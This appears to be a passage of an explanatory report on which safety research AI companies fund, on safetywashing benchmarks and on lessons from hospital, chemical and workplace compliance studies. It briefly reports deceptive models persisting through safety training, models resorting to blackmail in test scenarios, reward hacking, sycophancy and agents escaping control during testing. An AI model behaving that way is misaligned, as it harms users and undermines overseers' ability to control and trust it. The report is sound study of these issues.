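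## Which safety and alignment research companies choose to fund

The dispute over the Superalignment team's computing power was about how much safety research OpenAI would pay for. The choice of research topic also affects whether the company or the public gets most of the benefit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three reasons for a company to fund safety research: it can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Under the cost calculation described earlier, a company has the least reason to fund research that mainly lowers risks to other people.

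| Research | Benefit to the product | Help with rules or reputation | Benefit to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Large, because the model becomes more helpful | Fewer offensive or illegal answers | Less help for users with harmful aims |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Small, though they may show how to build better AI agents | Large, because laws and safety frameworks call for them | Large if a bad result can change or stop a release |
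| Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings | Uncertain and probably long-term | Impresses technical recruits and could help with laws on explaining decisions | Could reveal deception or dangerous knowledge |
| Studies of harm after release | Some, for instance when they reduce factual errors | Mixed, because the findings could support lawsuits | Large if the company acts on them |

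Most research serves several purposes, so its topic alone does not reveal why a company funds it. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful.

Research that could hurt the company is more revealing. Anthropic's researchers pioneered "model organisms of misalignment", models they deliberately build with a dangerous trait to study it. In 2024 they found that models trained to deceive generally remained deceptive after safety training. Delaney and colleagues point out that such findings could alarm the public and encourage regulation. The findings could also make a company more likely to be found negligent if it knew about a danger and an accident followed.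 Sincere concern is a likely reason Anthropic does this work, though the work may also help it recruit safety researchers.

### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on technical ways to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if it was on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to the best fit among 11 areas, and used a language model to check their choices.

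| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI models | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as AI with mathematical guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
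| Multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control, which limits the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

The largest research area also has the clearest commercial value. Interpretability came second, although its commercial benefits are much less clear, and Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than any general business incentive.

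They expected three areas to remain neglected without outside funding. Safety by design is slow and speculative, and research on model organisms brings legal and reputational risks. In multi-agent safety, it can be hard to tell which developer is to blame for an accident, so each has less reason to prevent one. A company may have done more research than the number of papers counted suggests. Google DeepMind had studied cooperation between AI systems in papers that did not meet the inclusion criteria, and companies may keep robustness research secret because it could help attackers.

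The counts are now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do more research on control if outsiders showed it was promising. By August 2026, OpenAI had prioritized monitoring its models' written reasoning, which is a form of control. Anthropic has also continued to publish uncomfortable findings. In 2025 its researchers described fictional scenarios in which models might resort to blackmail or leak information. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) used such scenarios to test models from several developers, so the work also helped people outside Anthropic.

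*Whose Safety?* (2026) traces a wider shift that includes university research. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, threats and limiting what models can do rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers, so the size of the change is uncertain. If the field grew, the number of interpretability papers may also have risen even as their share fell. Repeating the 2024 count for the same three companies would show more clearly whether the companies' priorities have changed.

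### Research on harm after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on bias.

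The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where using AI poses risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The eight areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, so they do not show what share of companies' safety research addressed such risks.

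The universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper. They published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medicine, while the companies published eight and nine. The companies came closest on accuracy, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. This fits a commercial motive, since customers notice false answers and faulty code. Only six company papers concerned behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

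Keyword searches are imprecise. Strauss and colleagues counted reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored, as a behavioural risk, although developers often study it before release. They also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their test results. A company may also study its users' conversations and fix the problems it finds without publishing a paper. That can protect users, but outsiders cannot check the work or learn from it.

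The companies' motives are also unclear. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the belief that the main danger is a catastrophe caused by the model itself. A company that sincerely held that belief might publish little about addictive chatbots even without a commercial motive. Universities face a further obstacle because they rarely have access to records of how people use the products. Strauss and colleagues roughly estimate that only 15–35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release, with a similar split at companies and universities. They propose giving approved researchers privacy-protected access to usage records, with some legal protection for companies that provide it.

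According to *Brainrot* (2026), safety papers at leading AI conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from 9% to 12% of the total. But *Brainrot* argues that addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities by relying on AI, are still overlooked. Anthropic says it studies AI's effects on the economy and has committed $200 million to work with governments on the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This is a large commitment to studying effects after release, but research on jobs will not show whether a chatbot is harming its users.

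### Safetywashing

A company can also choose a safety measure that improves whenever its models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting research as safety work when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties. Suppose a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has "safety" in its name but mostly measures general ability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score and announce progress on safety.

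To find such benchmarks, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

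*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)*

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If five models are in the same order on both lists except for two neighbours that swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues report correlations with capability as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. A test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. A company could improve its TruthfulQA score by building a more capable model, but that would probably worsen its sycophancy score.

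Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. That figure depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, and they included MT-Bench, which rates a chatbot's answers in conversation.

They also found that Google DeepMind had reported a misleading measure of bias. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, which its creators meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind presented scores on the clear questions as a safety result, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

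The problem has persisted. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new commercial model.

A safety property can be important despite a high correlation. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may mislead fewer people, even if it improved only because it was larger. Ren and colleagues conclude only that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

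Comparing different models also reveals little about a technique applied to one model. If researchers train two copies of a model differently, and one becomes more truthful without becoming more capable, the technique used on that copy has probably worked. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

How closely a safety benchmark correlates with general capability can also depend on which models and scores researchers use. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The score for correctly recognising safe behaviour had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. A score that also counted unsafe behaviour had a correlation of 0.71 among the same 20. A company could therefore choose models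 and scores that make the same benchmark look closely tied to capability or almost independent of it. The correlation test is useful for raising suspicion of safetywashing, but a single figure is weak proof.

### When useful research reduces harm

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument serves Anthropic's business, but it is often right. A coding agent that obeys its limits is easier to sell and less likely to break into someone else's computer. A commercial return also gives a company a reason to continue safety work when public attention fades.

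The argument fails when customers prefer the riskier product. Some people enjoy a chatbot that always agrees with them, so a company that reduces sycophancy might lose users. Safety research can also make AI usable for more tasks. Suppose a new technique cuts the rate of serious errors from two in 10,000 tasks to one, and customers who now trust the model increase their use from 1 million tasks to 3 million. Serious errors would rise from 200 to 300. The benefits of the extra tasks might justify this, particularly if people made more errors when they did the work themselves, but the lower error rate alone would not show that harm had fallen.

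### Whether testing laws have changed research

Delaney and colleagues predicted that regulation would encourage companies to develop safety tests. A company that designs its own tests can fit them to its models and working methods, but it can also make them look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass. They based this prediction on incentives and did not measure whether any law had changed what companies studied.

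The shift in *Whose Safety?* towards defences and threats is consistent with that prediction, but most of it happened too early for the new laws to be the cause. The data run from 2020 to 2025, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026. *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of large language models and chatbots. Companies also needed more tests for the voluntary frameworks they had been publishing since 2023.

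There are some hints that legal requirements affect which safety work companies do. The EU code apparently led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation in its legal framework document, and ethics staff at other companies said that required work left less time for other problems. A better test would compare research on risks that companies must report, such as cyberattacks, with research on risks outside SB 53, such as addictive chatbots, before and after the law took effect. A clear shift towards required topics could still reduce harm if those topics were the most dangerous.

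### Budgets, staff and publications

Spending would be better evidence of a company's priorities than the number of papers it publishes, but most recent figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said that 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. For research and development driven by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic chose the week and decided which work counted as safety. The figures also don't cover staff pay, and interpretability research may need more staff time and less computing power than model training.

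These percentages are hard to convert into a budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but part of that paid for running Claude for customers. If half went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety would have received about $270 million in those six months. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its share sale, but it acknowledged there that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

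Staffing figures are also hard to check. Anthropic says it moved about 150 engineers to safety work, but outsiders do not know what share of its technical staff this represents.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to 2025. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Finke had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic website, so the fall may not be real.

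Another reader objected that AI companies publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects. Safety would then be 60% of its publications but only 20% of its research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. If a company became more secretive about its capability research, its publications could look more focused on safety even if its spending had not changed.

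Investors may obtain better figures, since they have reason to ask what safety costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the public prospectus from October 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. But the same prospectus shows that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which was probably expensive. A company seeking investors has good reason to sound commercially cautious, so the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the prospectus's tone.

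## What studies found about compliance programmes and actual harm

In some older industries, researchers can compare what companies do for safety with how much harm follows. American hospitals report data breaches, chemical plants report the toxic substances they release, and insurers record injuries at work. Even with these records, it is hard to tell whether a programme prevented harm, because companies choose which programmes to adopt and how hard to look for problems.

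### How a useless programme can look good and a useful one bad

The numbers in these two examples are invented. Of 200 factories of equal size, 100 are careful and have two injuries a year per 100 workers, while 100 are careless and have six. A new safety certificate has no effect on injuries. Eighty careful factories get it because they already meet most of its terms, and 20 careless ones get it too. The certified factories then average 2.8 injuries a year per 100 workers, and the uncertified ones 5.2. It would be true to advertise that certified factories have 46% fewer injuries, although the certificate prevented none. If careless factories were more eager than careful ones to get the certificate, perhaps to improve their image, a certificate that did prevent injuries could look harmful.

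In the second example, a software company has 100 security incidents a year and notices 30. It hires a monitoring team that prevents 40 incidents and notices 80% of the remaining 60. The company now reports 48 incidents, 60% more than before, although the true number has fallen by 40%. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping the reported total low would have an incentive to dismiss the team.

Researchers can reduce the first problem by comparing each company with its own past, or with similar companies that did not adopt the programme. Random assignment, which some studies of workplace inspection have used, is better still. The second problem is harder to fix, because the programme itself changes how many incidents the company finds. This problem is smaller for harms that are hard to miss, such as deaths.

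### Security technology and data breaches in hospitals

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) tested the difference between symbolic and substantive adoption of IT security at about 80% of American hospitals. The study matched its sample, which grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, to 938 publicly reported data breaches.

Angst and colleagues measured each hospital's investment by counting its security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint readers. US law requires hospitals to protect patient data but lets them choose most of the technology. Two hospitals could therefore own the same products even if only one had trained its staff and connected the products to its other systems. The researchers call the other hospital's adoption symbolic. No database records this difference, so they had to infer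 it.

Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, a statistical method based on the assumption that a population contains hidden groups, each following its own path over time. The method estimates each group's path and how likely each hospital is to belong to each group. In the two-group model, the chance of a breach rose steeply in one group and stayed low and nearly flat after 2006 in the other. They identified the first group as symbolic adopters and the second as substantive adopters.

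They then checked whether the hospitals' characteristics fitted these names. They had used organisational theory to predict that seven kinds of hospital would be more likely to adopt symbolically. This held for six kinds, which were hospitals that were smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based, in smaller health systems, or slower to adopt unusual technology. Teaching hospitals, the seventh kind, were more likely to be in the substantive group.

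At the average level of security technology, the model's estimated gap between the groups in the chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points in 2006, 9 points in 2009 and 38 points in 2013. The 2013 gap can apply to only a few hospitals, because only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (about 2%) had a recorded breach that year. If the symbolic group had at least a 38% chance of a breach, it can have contained only about 5% of hospitals.

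More technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. In the symbolic group, each additional technology was associated with a slightly faster rise in the odds of a breach. In the substantive group, each was associated with 46% higher odds in 2005 and no statistically significant change in the trend afterwards. Angst and colleagues had expected substantive adopters' risk to fall over time, but it stayed level. They suggest that a hospital with advanced security may attract hackers, either because it advertises its defences or because it has more data worth stealing. They also tested whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy more technology and found little evidence of this. Better detection could also explain the results, since the technologies they counted included intrusion detection systems.

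The results are weaker evidence about symbolic adoption than the names of the groups suggest. The researchers never observed how hospitals trained staff or used their technology. They sorted hospitals by their breach histories, so the group they called symbolic would naturally have more breaches. The six correct predictions are stronger evidence, but they have other explanations. A small, old hospital might have more breaches because it has obsolete computers and little money to replace them, however seriously its managers take security.

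The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches may also have affected their results. They counted a breach in a health system against every hospital in that system, because most hospitals shared an electronic index of patients. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, whereas an earlier study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found 234 in the same databases. The larger count makes sense if a breach exposes patients throughout the system, but it can also make one head office's mistake look like carelessness at dozens of hospitals.

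### Spending before a breach, after a breach and under a law

The earlier study, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), separated proactive investment, made before an organisation has had a breach, from reactive investment, made afterwards. It did not need hidden groups to do this. It covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

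Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates a hazard ratio for each factor, the number by which it multiplies the rate at which organisations have breaches. In a version of the analysis based on the estimated cost of security products, proactive spending had a hazard ratio of 0.960, so each extra unit of it was associated with a 4% lower breach rate. Reactive spending had a ratio of almost exactly 1, meaning it was associated with almost no change in the rate. They report that this version agreed with their main analysis, which counted products.

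Proactive spending appeared to do less where the law required security measures. To find its effect there, the model multiplies two ratios:

*0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.991*

The same unit of spending was therefore associated with a breach rate less than 1% lower, compared with 4% lower where there was no such requirement. The size of this difference is uncertain because the estimate is slightly less than twice its standard error. A plausible explanation, given in the Temple University summary, is that organisations under a legal mandate may aim to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face.

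In the same model, the law had a hazard ratio of 0.212, meaning that among organisations with no measured security spending, those under a legal requirement had about a fifth of the breach rate of those without one. The results therefore do not suggest that the law made hospitals less safe. Voluntary spending might have had less effect under the law because the law had already dealt with the most obvious weaknesses.

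*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), by the same researchers, had similar findings. It used data from 243 hospitals and treated data protection and compliance as separate outcomes. According to Kroll (2014), a security company whose surveys supplied the data, compliance improved protection at the worst hospitals, but hospitals that kept a security plan up to date gained far more from their spending. Kroll sells security advice, so it has an interest in the second finding. The first finding fits the idea that the law sets a floor, which helps most where an organisation would otherwise have done very little.

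The benefit of proactive spending may also be partly a selection effect. Hospitals that invest before a breach may be better managed in other ways than those that invest after one. The model corrects for self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are difficult to test. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, a summary by co-author Johnson, states that proactive investment lowers hospitals' costs and protects patients better. The data support this as a reasonable bet more than as an established effect.

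The pattern may extend beyond hospitals. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years and concluded that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company is also more aware of threats and how to counter them.

### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reassured investors after the Bhopal disaster. Researchers were unusually well placed to study whether it also reduced pollution, because American plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases whether or not they belong to the programme.

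*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members. It used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. It estimated what each plant would normally emit, given its size and line of business, and measured how far the plant's actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

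Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, and more of their business was in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. A simple comparison of members and non-members in 1990 would therefore have made the programme look harmful before it had done anything. King and Lenox instead compared how quickly the two groups reduced their emissions:

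| Yearly reduction in emissions, compared with non-members before 1990 | Before 1990 | 1990 to 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | Baseline | 10.8 percentage points faster |
| Members | 1.9 points slower | 0.2 points slower |

Before the programme, members and non-members were improving at about the same rate, and the 1.9-point gap between them was not statistically significant. After it began, non-members improved considerably faster than before, while members sped up very little. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions while falling behind non-members.

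The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at the years after 1990 and compared each company with itself over time. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left in those years. Their models also explained little of the variation between companies, partly because a plant's emissions can stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly.

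King and Lenox blame opportunism. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets that members had to meet. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the trade association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Outsiders could not easily tell members apart, so a dirty company could join to look like the others, and a member could adopt the codes in name only.

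King and Lenox mention two other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have drawn attention to companies that stayed out, and so pushed them to clean up. In that case the programme did reduce pollution, but it did so among non-members, which made members look worse by comparison.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator could punish them. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest from this comparison that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders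 who can impose penalties.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed effects. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership in Responsible Care had raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001, compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership had cut accidents by around two-thirds. If both results are right, the programme failed to reduce pollution but worked well at preventing accidents. This is plausible, because the industry created Responsible Care after an accident, and neighbours are much more likely to notice an explosion than a gradual release.

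Those studies cover the years before outside certification became a general requirement. The industry replied to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King said a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

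These accounts describe a change in safety activity, in the form of stricter rules, but don't show that emissions fell as a result. A fair test would compare members with similar non-members before and after certification began, and count accidents as well as pollution.

### A certified management system and injuries at work

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, examined injuries at nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Some had adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and the rest were a control group of similar companies that had not. A company that adopts the standard documents how it does its work, checks that staff follow the documents, corrects faults and pays an outside auditor to certify the result.

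Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. The standard covers the quality of products and services, so any benefit to workers was a side effect. The result mildly eases the concern that rigid routines would injure people, but it is not strong evidence that certification protects workers.

Both results can be true if a few severe injuries account for most of the cost. Suppose a company has 20 minor injuries costing $1,000 each and one severe injury costing $200,000. Preventing five of the minor injuries reduces the number of injuries by 24% but the cost by only 2%. A programme that deals mainly with minor hazards can therefore reduce the number of injuries, which is the figure managers usually watch, while preventing little of the harm.

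The adopters were probably stronger companies to begin with, in ways the matching missed, and stronger companies might have had fewer injuries anyway. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business than the companies matched to them. Certification may have helped them win customers, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap by itself.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), by the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan, distinguishes safety work from the safety of work, which people often treat as the same thing. Safety work is activity whose stated purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, training sessions, audits and meetings. The safety of work is how well people avoid harm while doing the organisation's ordinary work. Some safety work changes the physical conditions of a job, for instance by putting a guard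 on a machine. Much of it serves other purposes, which helps to explain why it continues even when nobody can show that it prevents accidents.

One purpose of safety work is social. In a meeting about safety, managers can show that they care and staff can feel looked after. Another purpose is to demonstrate safety to customers, regulators or courts. A third is administrative, because an organisation needs to decide who is responsible for what and keep track of it.

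A repair crew might fill in a hazard form every morning and then do the job exactly as it would have without the form. The form would still reassure the crew's families, satisfy the customer and show the supervisor where everyone is working. But managers may count completed forms as protection and leave a dangerous ladder in use.

Rae and Provan describe a gap between doing safety work and achieving safety. If a ladder has a signed form for every day of the year, the forms show that the safety work took place, but not that the ladder was safe. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not measure how much safety work is useless.

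Some paperwork reduces harm indirectly. A worker can point to a written procedure when a supervisor tells her to skip a step. A record of past faults helps an engineer see that three small failures have the same cause. Chemical companies' emission reports don't reduce emissions by themselves, but King and Lenox needed them to compare members with non-members. Work that serves social or administrative purposes can also contribute to safety, since people who trust their managers are more likely to report a problem, and people in a confused organisation may leave a known fault for someone else to fix.

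This reply does not justify every form. If a document has an indirect use, someone should be able to name a person who used it and something that person did differently. A company could take 50 old risk assessments and check how many led to a change in the work, a repair or a refusal. An assessment that changed nothing may still have confirmed that a job was safe, so a low number would not prove the assessments worthless. But if none of the 50 had found a problem, the company would have reason to doubt that its assessments could detect one.

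### Applying this evidence to AI companies

The worst harms that AI laws address are too rare to study in the same way. Angst and colleagues analysed 938 breaches. Suppose ten AI companies operate for five years without causing a catastrophe. By a common rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* observations, the highest rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about *3 ÷ n*. With 50 company-years, that is 6% a year for each company, or about one catastrophe every 20 months on average across all ten. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be far too little evidence to show that their safety frameworks worked.

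A control group is also hard to find. King and Lenox could compare 130 members with well over 1,000 other companies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and SB 53 applied to all the large developers on the same day. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would not isolate the effect of a policy, because they differ in their models, customers and staff.

AI products also change much faster than chemical plants do. If a developer introduces a new safeguard together with a new model and incidents then fall, the cause could be the safeguard, the new model, or customers using it for safer tasks. Hospitals also changed their technology during the nine-year study, but firewalls served much the same purpose throughout. Developers would probably stop using an AI safeguard before researchers had nine years of data on it.

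Some lessons apply across technologies. The number of security products a hospital owned was a poor predictor of its safety, so the number of tests in a system card is unlikely to be a good predictor of an AI model's safety. Responsible Care shows the risk of letting members set their own targets and assess themselves without penalties. SB 53 also lets developers set their own targets, but it adds fines. The hospital results suggest that a legal minimum could improve safety most among the least careful developers, if it requires something of them.

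Many AI failures are common enough to count. OpenAI, for example, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, because 80 failures in 10,000 tests would be far more worrying than 80 in 10 million. The count also depends on how hard the company looked for failures. Developers could report a rate, such as unauthorised actions per million tasks, using a shared definition. Outsiders could review a random sample of records with equal care each quarter, so that a company would not appear more dangerous just because it had improved its own monitoring.

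A drop in common failures would still be only partial evidence that catastrophes had become less likely. The Californian employers had fewer injuries without lower injury costs, and an AI developer might stop thousands of small rule violations without preventing the most serious one. The evidence is stronger when small failures and catastrophes have the same cause. For example, an AI agent that escapes a test environment without doing any damage has got past the same barrier that would have to contain a more dangerous agent.

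## How inspections, audits and whistleblowers change conduct

Most evidence about an AI company's safety work comes from the company, which chooses what to test and what to publish. An inspector, an independent auditor or an employee who speaks up can provide evidence the company did not select. Outsiders can also impose consequences the company does not control, such as a fine or closure order.

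In the cost model described earlier, a fine gives a company a reason to change its product only if inspectors examine more than its documents.

| | Inspection | Independent audit | Disclosure by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | The workplace or product | The records, staff and systems that a law or contract opens | Whatever the employee comes across at work |
| Who pays | The public | Usually the audited company | The employee, if the company retaliates |
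| Who reads the result | The regulator | The company, and sometimes a regulator or the public | A manager, a regulator or a journalist |
| What may follow | A fine or an order to fix the fault | A correction, or action by a regulator | An investigation, or nothing |

### Random safety inspections in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has complained or had an accident, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to be more dangerous than others to begin with. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits.

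Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region that had a similar number of employees.

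The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because the injury logs that companies must keep can be misleading. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the company to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace becomes safer. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after federal inspectors fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s.

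| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | Excludes zero |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | Excludes zero |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspections did not appear to put firms out of business, since 4.4% of the inspected firms did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the controls. The employment estimate suggests that any job losses were small, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

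Costs fell by more than the number of injuries did, so inspections may have mainly prevented severe injuries. That would be a better result than for the ISO 9001 quality standard, whose adopters had slightly fewer injuries but no lower costs. But a few serious accidents can change a cost estimate a lot, so the 9.4% fall in injuries is the more reliable figure.

The firms were small, with about 34 employees on average, and their compensation costs averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction would save roughly $33,000 over five years. Levine also estimated much larger savings, $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, by adding indirect costs such as lost production. Those indirect costs are based on what business executives told an insurance company in a survey.

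The study covers single-site firms with at least ten employees and does not test inspections that follow a complaint. It also does not capture improvements at firms that feared an inspection but never had one. It does not show whether injuries fell because firms repaired specific violations, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. This last gap matters for AI because an inspector who only enforces rules needs less expertise than one who must give good advice.

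### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required private pollution audits since 1996. Each plant with a high potential to pollute hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and certification, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

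Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system they studied produced unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

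Auditors reported that 93% of plants under the usual rules met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. When technicians from independent engineering colleges measured the same plants, they found that only 41% did. The auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73% of plants, but the technicians found only 19% in that range.

The experiment included 473 plants in two regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

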